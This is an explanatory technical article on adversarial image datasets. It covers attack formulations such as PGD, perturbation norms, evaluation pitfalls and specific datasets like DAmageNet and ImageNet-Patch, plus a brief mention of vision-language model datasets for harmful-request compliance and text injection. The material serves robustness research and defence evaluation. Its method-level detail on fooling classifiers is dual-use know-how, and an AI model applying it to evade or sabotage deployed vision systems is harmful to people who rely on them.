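# Diverse adversarial image datasets for testing vision models and their defences

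## Adversarial images, attacks and defences

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. A small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label, even though a person would still label the picture correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 and dates an effective method for fooling neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

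An adversarial image dataset is a collection of adversarial images, computed once and released as files so that researchers can test many models and defences on the same inputs. Much of the research starts from two standard collections of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

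### The attack problem

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The network turns these into one score per class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. During training, a loss function measures how badly the network did on each picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. An attacker changes the picture to increase the loss, without changing the weights.

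Swapping the cat for a truck would also change the label, so the definition has to rule that out. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) does this by requiring that the alteration change the machine's answer but not a human annotator's. People can't check every candidate picture, so in practice a distance stands in for the human's judgement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered picture as adversarial if it lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of the original and the classifier gets it wrong. This maximum distance ε is called the perturbation budget.

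This version assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows, which is true only if the budget is small enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the attack as an optimisation problem:

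maximise L(z, y) over all pictures z with d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, L the loss and d the distance, and every pixel value of z must stay in its legal range. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the loss is a convenient substitute because it responds gradually to small changes in the picture, which helps guide a search. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents this formulation alongside a second, which sets no budget and looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Both problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, so every practical attack is an approximation, and some are much better than others.

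### Measuring the change

The distance is nearly always a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to one number. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists four common ones. For example, an attacker might change a grey picture of three pixels from brightness 100, 150 and 200 to 104, 150 and 197, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The changes are +4, 0 and −3.

| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
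|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many values changed | 2 |
| l1 | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 |
| l2 | straight-line distance | √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5 |
| l-infinity | the largest single change | 4 |

Papers usually divide brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The l-infinity distance above becomes 4/255 and the l2 distance becomes 5/255, while l0 is a count and stays at 2. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most eight levels. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 from 0 to 11, since brightness cannot go below zero.

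That leaves 17 possible values for most of the 3,072 numbers. No test can try every permitted picture around a single photograph, because the count can run to about 3,780 digits.

The norms permit different alterations. An l2 budget of 0.5, also common for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change one colour value by about 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. Under the l-infinity budget of 8/255, no value can change by more than 8 levels, so only the second alteration is allowed.

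None of these norms measures what people see. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, although they use three of them, and later researchers have mostly kept the norms because they lack an equally precise alternative. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited picture of real threats, but they defend using it because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A model that withstands those changes may still fail against a less restricted attacker. Even this narrow problem has gone unsolved for a long time, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

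### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each number in the picture, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Training computes the same kind of quantity for the network's weights. For an l-infinity budget, one round of PGD is

new z = P( z + α · sign(gradient of L at z) )

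where α is the step size and P is projection, meaning a return to the nearest permitted picture.

An attack on the same three-pixel picture might have a budget of eight levels and a step of three. If raising the first and third pixels increases the loss, and so does lowering the second, then 100, 150, 200 becomes 103, 147, 203 after one step and 106, 144, 206 after two. A third step would give 109, 141, 209, which is nine levels from the original at every pixel, so projection pulls the picture back to 108, 142, 208. The attack then recomputes the gradient at this new point. Raising the second pixel may now increase the loss, in which case that pixel moves to 145 while the other two stay at their limits. The attack repeats this process for a fixed number of rounds. With an l2 budget, projection instead shrinks the whole change in proportion until its length fits the budget.

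Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers restart it several times because the search can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual pictures, the peaks it reached had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better.

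That turned out to be too optimistic about the way people ran PGD. Croce and Hein traced failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network assigns almost 100% probability to the correct class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't use it to find a direction. They showed this on one published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but doing so made the attack work again and gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness, so the network had looked strong largely because of the scale of its outputs.

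### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give the specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of terrier for another.

Attacks also differ in what they require the attacker to know. In a white-box attack the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients; PGD in its basic form is white-box. A query-based attack sends pictures to the model and works from the replies. Some of these attacks need the model's probabilities, others only its final label, and NIST puts the number of queries for recent methods at typically under 1,000. A transfer attack may need no contact with the model at all. The attacker computes adversarial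 examples against a source model, which papers also call a surrogate or substitute, and then tries them on the target model, the system under test. This works because different networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. ("Target model" has nothing to do with "targeted attack"; the overlap is unfortunate.)

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Without one, a claim of robustness is hard to test, because the defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of bounds. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep replaceable information secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, but not the design.

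### Clean and robust accuracy

Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of 100 pictures before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A tester then runs an attack on those 90 and finds an adversarial example for 30. A second attack succeeds on 25, including 15 on which the first attack also succeeded. Together the attacks succeed on 40 pictures. The model still labels 50 of the original 100 correctly, so its robust accuracy under the two attacks is 50%.

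Robust accuracy here is lower than the 60% left by the stronger attack alone, because an attacker can choose the best method for each picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accordingly recommends scoring each picture by whichever attack does best on it. Some papers report an attack success rate instead. Dong and colleagues' definition for untargeted attacks counts only pictures that the model got right before the attack, so the rate here would be 40 out of 90, or 44%. Robust accuracy and attack success rate therefore need not add up to 100%.

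Clean and robust accuracy both matter, because a model can be unaffected by attacks and still be useless. A program that answers "cat" to everything scores 10% on CIFAR-10's test set, and no attack can lower that. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier in the same comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy.

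### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the network during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to generate these examples against the network's current weights before each update. The method requires a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy. Across the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 that Bunzel could match with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

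Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a purifier before it. The purifier tries to remove the perturbation from the image, for instance by compressing the image or recreating it with a generative model. One purifier can serve many classifiers, but an attacker who knows about it can attack the purifier and classifier together.

Defences in general have a poor record. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

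### Stored images and live attacks

A defence can be tested with a stored dataset or a live attack. A stored dataset gives every system the same adversarial images, computed earlier against one or more source models, while a live attack computes new images for each system. The 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) used the first method. The organisers ran all the submitted attacks on a set of pictures, then ran every submitted defence on all the results. This makes the comparison even, and it saves computation because nobody has to repeat the attack for each new defence. But for any system that was not a source model, a stored dataset is a transfer attack.

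The difference in difficulty can be very large. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images from several sources. The last three rows below use the same attack, seven steps of PGD at 8/255, and differ only in the source model.

| Images given to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| Computed against a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| Computed against a separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
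| Computed against the network itself | 50.0% |

This network would have looked almost immune if it had been tested on a released set of images saved from the normally trained copy, which lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points. A live attack with seven steps lowered it by 37.3 points, and increasing the attack to twenty steps brought accuracy down further, to 45.8%. These are old results on one network, and the gap between saved and live attacks depends heavily on the source model, as the middle rows show.

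The gap has a partly logical explanation. A model is robust on a picture if it gives the right answer for every permitted alteration of it. One stored image that produces a wrong answer disproves this, provided the image stays within the budget, still shows what its label says, and comes from an original that the model classified correctly. A right answer on a stored image settles only that image, and the number of permitted alterations has thousands of digits. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

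A live attack cannot prove that a model is robust either, because it too examines only a tiny part of the permitted set. It gives an upper bound on robustness, which a stronger attack may lower. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed group of four attacks, on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy fell below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 of the models. Most of the published figures had come from weaker live attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the gap between measured and true vulnerability "obscurity to an adversary". The gap is hard to detect because a weak attack can produce the same high score as a strong defence. Mathematical proofs of robustness avoid this problem for the images they cover, but the robustness they can guarantee is often far below what the best unproved defences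 appear to have.

So the live attack has to be a serious attempt to break the particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. Against a purifier, this can mean replacing a gradient that the purifier makes unusable (BPDA) or averaging gradients over many runs of a randomised purifier (EOT). Stored images were not made this way unless their makers targeted the same purifier in advance. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand attacks that ignore it, but that this is very little evidence that it will withstand an attacker who has studied it.

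## What existing adversarial image datasets contain

Most released sets of adversarial images come from one attack, run at one perturbation budget against one source model or a small group of them. The most fully documented sets start from ImageNet photographs. (ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench sound like further examples, but they are suites of attacks to run live and hold no finished images.)

### DAmageNet

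Two different datasets are called DAmageNet. *DAmageNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) released 96,020 adversarial images in December 2019. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020), by much the same team, presented 50,000 images in January 2020. Both papers give the same download address, so a result on DAmageNet is ambiguous unless the version is specified.

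The attack behind the 2020 set works on attention heat maps. For a given picture and class, a heat map shows how much each pixel contributed to that class's score. Chen and colleagues noticed that networks of quite different designs produce similar maps for the same picture, so an attack that disrupts the map in one network has a good chance of disrupting it in others. The attack lowers this quantity:

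log ‖h(z, y)‖₁ − log ‖h(z, y′)‖₁ − λ · L(z, y)

Here z is the altered picture, y is its correct label and y′ is the class with the second-highest probability. The heat map for a class is h, and ‖·‖₁ is the l1 norm over the map's entries. L is the cross-entropy loss, and λ is set to 1,000 so that the two parts have a similar influence. Lowering the total weakens the map for y relative to the map for y′ and raises L.

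The method uses logarithms because raw heat-map values differ a lot between networks, and a difference of logarithms depends only on the ratio of the two maps. In a trial with ResNet50 as the source model, images made with a plain difference fooled another network, DenseNet121, 50.2% of the time. Taking logarithms raised the rate to 74.9%, and adding the cross-entropy term raised it to 78.7%, compared with 67.8% for ordinary PGD. For the dataset, Chen and colleagues also computed the gradient on dimmed copies of each picture, which raised the rate to about 90% in the ResNet50 trials.

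The paper measures the size of a change by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change across all colour values. For the three-pixel example in the previous section, with changes of +4, 0 and −3, the RMSE is √(25/3), or about 2.9 levels. In the paper's experiments, the attack stopped once RMSE passed 7 levels, usually after about ten steps, and no single value could move by more than about 25 levels. The finished dataset has an average RMSE of 7.23. An attack with the common l-infinity limit of 8/255 cannot exceed an RMSE of 8, so the typical change in DAmageNet is about as large as in a full-strength attack of that kind, but individual values can move three times as far.

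Chen and colleagues chose VGG19 as the source model for the dataset. Of the five source models they compared, VGG19 produced the images that transferred best, fooling seven other networks between 73.5% and 91.4% of the time. They then attacked all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and tested 19 models on the resulting images.

| Models tested | Error on original pictures | Error on DAmageNet |
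|---|---|---|
| VGG19, the source model | 38.6% | 99.99% |
| Twelve other undefended networks | 17.8–38.5% | 86.3–99.9% |
| Five adversarially trained Inception-type networks | 20.0–24.5% | 70.7–82.2% |
| One adversarially trained network with denoising layers | 32.2% | 35.4% |

These error rates include images the model misclassified before the attack, so they are not attack success rates. For NASNetLarge, the most accurate network in the comparison, error rose from 17.8% to 86.3%.

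In the last row, one published defence, a network with layers that smooth its internal signals, lost only 3.2 points. This result is easy to miss because the paper's summary figures are "over 85%" and "over 70%". The network may be much more robust than the others, or VGG19's images may transfer badly to it. A live attack on the network would help to tell which.

Chen and colleagues also tried four ways of cleaning the images before classification: JPEG compression, pixel deflection, randomisation and total variance minimisation, which smooths the picture. None helped much. Across the 13 undefended networks, the largest improvement was 4.5 points, when randomisation lowered Xception's error from 90.6% to 86.0%. JPEG compression never lowered error by more than 3.1 points. On the network with denoising layers, randomisation raised error from 35.4% to 55.5%.

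These cleaning steps may still be useful in other cases. The same paper includes a smaller test of the same four steps on other images, in which the results for DenseNet121 differed considerably depending on how the attacker made the images.

| Loss attacked and source model | Error without cleaning | Error after cleaning, range over the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD), ResNet50 | 81.2% | 64.0–69.7% |
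| Attention, ResNet50 | 90.5% | 78.0–83.7% |
| Attention, VGG19 (DAmageNet) | 96.1% | 93.8–95.3% |

Cleaning recovered up to 17 points on images generated with the PGD loss, but only about 2 on DAmageNet. Part of this gap arises because the smaller PGD test excluded images that the model misclassified before they were altered. DAmageNet includes such images, and cleaning will rarely correct them. Even so, someone who tested a purifier on only one of these sets would judge it very differently from someone who tested it only on the other. The comparison also omits how much accuracy each cleaning step loses on unaltered photographs, so readers can't tell whether a few points of recovery are worthwhile.

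The December 2019 version differs in nearly every respect. Its pictures come from ImageNet's training set, roughly 100 per class, and the average RMSE is only about 3.8. Chen and colleagues withheld the attack and the source model, promising to explain the method in a later paper. They tested 15 networks but no defences. The networks had error rates of 81.8% to 100% on the adversarial pictures and 4.8% to 22.5% on the originals. The rates on the originals are low partly because networks of this kind learn from ImageNet's training pictures, so they had probably seen these photographs before.

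Five of the 15 networks, with quite different designs, misread 100.0% of the 2019 images. The makers may have started with about 100,000 pictures and kept only the ones that fooled those five, which would explain the result, but this is a guess. According to the paper, however, the team did not access the tested networks when generating the images.

All these results describe networks from before 2020. Published tests of either DAmageNet on newer designs are hard to find, so the 85% figure should not be assumed to hold for them.

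### ImageNet-Patch

DAmageNet's attack changes the whole picture slightly, whereas a patch attack can change a small area by any amount, as a sticker would. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten square patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each designed to make a network report a particular class, such as "banana", "sock" or "soap dispenser". On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch covers about 5% of the area. This resembles an l0 budget (see the previous section) of 7,500 colour values out of 150,528, except that the values must form one block.

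Computing a patch takes a long search, and the point of the dataset is that Pintor and colleagues have already done it. They wanted patches that would work on networks they had never seen, anywhere on a photograph and at a slight tilt, so they put all these requirements into one optimisation problem:

minimise, over all patches p, the average over random placements A of Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ + A(p), t)

Here t is the class the attacker wants, xⱼ is a training photograph and Lₘ is network m's loss for the label t, which is low when the network assigns t a high probability. The plus sign means that the patch, after placement A, replaces the pixels beneath it.

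In each round of the search, the program pastes the current patch on each of 20 photographs, with a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a random shift of up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. It runs every patched photograph through three networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, adds up the 60 resulting losses, and adjusts the patch to lower the total. Pintor and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds for each patch. A pattern that fooled only AlexNet would leave 40 of the 60 losses high, so the search favours patterns that work on all three networks. The random placements similarly favour patterns that work across different positions and angles.

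To build the dataset, Pintor and colleagues pasted each patch at random placements on 5,000 other validation photographs, producing 50,000 images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the same 5,000 photographs. The team reported detailed results for 15 models in five groups of three, and the table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Answers naming the patch's class |
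|---|---|---|---|
| The three networks used to make the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% |
| Training on distorted or otherwise varied pictures | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% |
| Training on much more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% |

The patches did far more damage to the three networks used to make them than to the other 12, where they mostly caused errors without producing the class the attacker wanted. This is clearest for the adversarially trained models, which almost never predicted the patch's target class but still lost 14.5 points of accuracy. Pintor and colleagues describe that loss as similar to the one for ordinary training, but the average loss there was noticeably larger, at 23.6 points. The adversarially trained models did start with lower accuracy, however, and both groups ended at about the same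 level.

Each group has only three models, and some of the averages combine very different results. In the group trained on varied pictures, one model lost 13.7 points and another lost 37.5. Pintor and colleagues concluded that this kind of training does not generally help against patches.

A patch can also cause an error just by covering the object. To check for this, the team compared their patches with randomly generated ones on all 127 models. With random patches, a model's accuracy closely tracked its accuracy on clean pictures. The relationship was looser with the optimised patches, and adversarially trained models in particular did better than their clean accuracy would predict, though their advantage was smaller than it is against the small perturbations they were trained on. The optimised patches therefore measure something beyond ordinary accuracy, but a careful user would also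 run the random patches and report the difference.

Unlike DAmageNet, this set has been retested recently. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied the ten patches to 5,000 photographs from a 100-class part of ImageNet and tested ten classifiers. The accuracy of ResNet-18, one of the networks used to make the patches, fell from 76.1% to 29.8%, and that of ResNet-50 fell from 82.7% to 60.9%. But two vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of a picture, lost little accuracy. ViT-B/16 fell from 85.1% to 82.7% and Swin-Tiny from 85.7% to 83.7%.

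A stored set can therefore become less informative as designs change. Pintor and colleagues made the patches on three convolutional networks, the newest from 2016. These networks build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The transformers may be resistant to patches in general, or only to patches computed on such different networks, and a two-point loss on ImageNet-Patch is consistent with either. The two transformer designs date from 2020 and 2021, so the retest doesn't cover the most recent models.

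Kumar and Agarwal also found that ordinary noise makes the patches more effective. With impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, accuracy on patched pictures fell from 60.9% to 12.5% for ResNet-50 and from 82.7% to 62.8% for ViT-B/16. Their comparison doesn't include noise alone, so some of that drop may come from the noise rather than the patch. However, the share of ResNet-50's answers that matched the patch's class, such as "banana", rose from 7.0% to 30.3%. This is better evidence that the noise and patch interact, because noise alone should not favour that class. Kumar and Agarwal's dataset contains 40,000 patched photographs and 48,000 with both a patch and noise, and is intended for programs that detect patches.

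### The model-parsing dataset

DAmageNet and ImageNet-Patch each fix the attack and the source. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied both to find out whether an adversarial image carries traces of the model it was computed against. If it does, an investigator who found such an image in circulation could work out what kind of model the attacker had used.

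This needed many source models that differ in known ways. Yao and colleagues built them from every combination of four properties:

- architecture: ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 or VGG13
- kernel size, the width of the neighbourhood each filter looks at: 3, 5 or 7 pixels
- activation function, the simple formula applied after each layer: ReLU, tanh or ELU
- sparsity, the share of weights removed after training: 0%, 37.5% or 62.5%

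That gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 models. They ran seven types of attack against these models. Three use gradients throughout: PGD, its one-step predecessor FGSM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against its success instead of fixing a budget. AutoAttack combines gradient-based and query-based methods. NES and ZO-signSGD estimate gradients from the model's outputs, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. Most budgets were 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 in the l-infinity norm, and 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the l2 norm. Counting norms and budgets separately gives 39 attack settings. Running all of them against all 135 models would produce 5,265 adversarial versions of a single photograph.

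The original images are small and come from the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Yao and colleagues used 80% of them to train a small network, the parser, to identify a source model's properties, and kept the rest for testing. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with the architecture fixed at ResNet9. The parser had to identify three properties, each with three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

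| Attack | Parser sees the adversarial image | Parser sees only the exact perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.6% | 95.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 35.4% | 96.7% |
| ZO-signSGD, 8/255 | 42.5% | 84.9% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 38.9% | 44.4% |

Gradient attacks leave a strong trace of the source model in the perturbation, but the underlying photograph can hide it almost completely, as it does with Carlini–Wagner attacks. An investigator normally has only the attacked image, so Yao and colleagues added a second network that first estimates the perturbation. This raised the PGD figure from 66.6% to 83.2%. Square Attack leaves little trace in any case, because it depends least on the model's internals.

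A parser trained on one attack usually failed on others, unless they were closely related. The l-infinity gradient attacks formed one group, the l2 attacks another, and NES and ZO-signSGD a third, with Square Attack on its own. A dataset built with these seven attacks may therefore contain only about four distinct kinds of perturbation. The results also suggest that a purifier trained on stored images could learn to remove the traces of particular attacks and source models, then fail on new ones.

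For ranking defences, Yao and colleagues' collection is mainly useful as an example of how to label a dataset, since it records the attack, budget and source for every image. They did not build it for that purpose, and its networks and images are small.

### Photographs chosen for being hard or easy

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its makers called them "natural adversarial examples", but they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because nobody altered them. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the makers collected photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, ran a ResNet-50 on them, and deleted every picture that the network labelled correctly or mislabelled with low confidence. They then manually removed pictures with several objects.

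The remaining images are ones that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified, so that network scores badly on them by construction. Similar networks also did badly. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports only 2% accuracy for DenseNet-121, a 2017 design. This figure should not be used to judge current models, because DenseNet-121 is old and closely related to the network used to select the images. No attacker altered the images, so there is no perturbation budget and no perturbation for a purifier to remove. Chen and colleagues attribute errors on such sets to poor generalisation and errors on DAmageNet to over-sensitivity.

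Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, collected more than 15,000 photographs that are unusually hard to attack. They called the set ImageNet-R, a name it shares with a better-known collection of paintings, embroidery and other renditions. They tested a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image, using PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) against a ResNet. The defended network scored 93.9% on the hard-to-attack photographs and 5.9% on non-robust ones. Few test sets would be this lopsided, but even a modest surplus of hard-to-attack starting pictures would make a purifier look more effective than it is.

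The 2017 contest described in the previous section, held at the NIPS machine-learning conference, produced another widely used set of starting images. Researchers often run their own attacks on its 1,000 development images, which have ImageNet labels. Papers that report results on "the NIPS 2017 dataset" therefore usually share the original images but not the adversarial ones, which can come from completely different attacks.

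### Printed patches, mixed benchmarks and generators

APRICOT, which Braunegg and colleagues published in 2020, shows whether an attack still works after being printed and photographed. The sets described so far can't show this because their images go straight from a file to the model. Pintor and colleagues describe APRICOT as 1,000 annotated photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, with variation in distance, position, lighting and viewing angle. The patches target object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a scene, so a classifier's robust accuracy is not the right measure for this dataset.

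*SPLAS* (Bian, 2025) is a benchmark of 50,000 images covering five kinds of difficulty, with ten images per ImageNet class for each kind. Only 10,000 of the images are adversarial. The rest are intrinsically difficult, have missing information, are low-resolution or contain speckle noise. The adversarial images have the usual limits of a stored set, and on the data page Bian leaves the details of the attack, the budget and the source model to a separate paper. Like the first DAmageNet, SPLAS uses ImageNet training images, so accuracy before the attack will tend to look too high.

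A stored set can also come from a generator that lets users choose the settings. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, presented at the WACV computer-vision conference in 2024) describes one. The generator divides a picture into small squares and adds ordinary distortions, such as Gaussian noise or blur, where they most disrupt the classifier. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) picks the squares, adding distortion to some and removing it from others at each step. Its reward is the fall in the correct class's probability relative to the l2 distance added. The method needs the model's probabilities but not its weights.

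Sarkar and colleagues made images at five levels of severity with ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and VGG-16 as source models. On CIFAR-10, each source model scored 0% on its own images, and the other two scored between 8.9% and 20.2%. They also compared their images with ImageNet-C, a standard set of images with noise, blur and other corruptions that don't target a particular model. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, their images caused more errors than ImageNet-C despite a smaller average l2 distance (58.8 against 99.3), because the distortion was carefully placed. Their changes are visible, though, and several times larger in l2 distance than those in DAmageNet, and they test a different kind of robustness.

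Some recent datasets also test vision-language models, which take images and text together and reply in text. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) provides 47,524 pairs of images and prompts for testing whether such models comply with harmful requests. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) provides 147 adversarial photographs for distinguishing attacks that only disturb a model's answer from attacks that insert the attacker's chosen text. Neither dataset has correct class labels for a model to recover, so neither gives a robust accuracy comparable with the figures above.

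### What each set varies

To learn why a defence fails, a tester needs to change the attack, the budget or the source model while holding the other two fixed. Few of these datasets allow this. The model-parsing dataset varies all three, but on small images. Sarkar and colleagues' generator also varies all three, if noise and blur count as different attacks.

| Set | Attack | Budget | Source model |
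|---|---|---|---|
| DAmageNet, 2019 | undisclosed | undisclosed; average RMSE about 3.8 | undisclosed |
| DAmageNet, 2020 | fixed | fixed; average RMSE 7.23 | fixed: VGG19 |
| ImageNet-Patch | fixed, with ten target classes | fixed: 50 × 50 pixels | fixed: three networks together |
| Model-parsing dataset | varied: seven types | varied: three or four settings per attack and norm | varied: 135 models |
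| NIPS 2017 development images | none | none | none |
| ImageNet-A | none | none | none; ResNet-50 as a filter |
| APRICOT | printed patches | no norm; distance, lighting and angle vary | object detectors |
| SPLAS, adversarial part | not on the data page | not on the data page | not on the data page |
| Sarkar and colleagues' generator | varied: noise, blur or a mixture | varied: five severities | varied: three models |
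| PHANTOM | varied: five types | no common measure | varied: six models |
| VisInject | fixed | fixed: 16/255 | varied: three groups of models |

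## Choosing the types of attack

Adding attacks to a dataset is useful only if they cause different failures. In this section, an attack type is the kind of change an attacker makes to an image, such as adding noise or shifting the colours. The method used to search for the best change is a separate choice, and very different attack types often use the same method, projected gradient descent (PGD).

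### The main families

| Family | What the attacker changes | What a failing model may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Dense noise (l-infinity, l2) | nearly every colour value, slightly | many faint clues added together |
| Sparse noise (l0, l1) | a few values, by a lot | a small number of pixels |
| Pixel shifts (StAdv, elastic) | the positions of pixels | exact positions of edges and parts |
| Colour changes (ReColor) | the colours, in a consistent way | exact colours |
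| JPEG-space changes | the strength of wave patterns in small blocks | regular local patterns |
| Frequency-domain changes | mostly fine detail | fine texture |
| LPIPS-bounded changes | anything, up to a perceptual distance | any of the above |
| Patches | one area, by any amount | one part of the picture |
| Generated images | the content, for example texture or lighting | any of the above |

The last column is only a rough guide, since a network can fail for several reasons at once.

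Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use a simple two-class problem to explain why a model can withstand dense noise and fail on sparse noise, or the reverse. Each input has one strong clue, which is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak, noisy clues that average +0.02 or −0.02. Dense noise that changes every number by 0.04 hardly affects the strong clue but reverses the average of the weak ones, so a model that adds up the weak clues fails. Sparse noise with an l1 budget of 2 barely changes the sum of the weak clues, which is about 200, but it can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, so a model that relies on that clue fails. They prove that, with budgets of this kind, no model for this problem can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Networks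 trained on photographs show a milder version of the same trade-off.

Pixel-shift attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes StAdv as giving each pixel its own small displacement, with a penalty that keeps the movement smooth. The elastic attack blurs the displacements to make them smooth. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the values along it change by 255 levels. A person would hardly notice, but the change far exceeds a noise limit of 8/255, so training against noise of that size gives no guarantee against pixel-shift attacks.

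ReColor searches for a function that turns each colour into a slightly different one, with a penalty that keeps the changes to similar colours alike. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. JPEG-space attacks alter these amounts and convert the result back into pixels. They are an obvious test for a purifier that relies on JPEG compression, because the compression may leave much of the change in place.

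Frequency-domain attacks also work on wave patterns, but they choose their changes according to what people can see. The supplement to *DASH*, a method for blending attacks, describes two of these attacks. SSAH penalises changes to coarse structure, so it mostly changes fine detail, while AdvDrop removes fine detail that people don't perceive. AdvDrop is difficult for purifiers because they would have to restore missing detail rather than remove added noise.

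LPIPS is a distance intended to match human perception better than the norms do. It passes two pictures through a trained network, usually an old one such as AlexNet, and adds up weighted squared differences between the network's activations. An attack with an LPIPS limit can combine noise, shifts and colour changes. But LPIPS itself relies on a neural network, so people still need to check the results.

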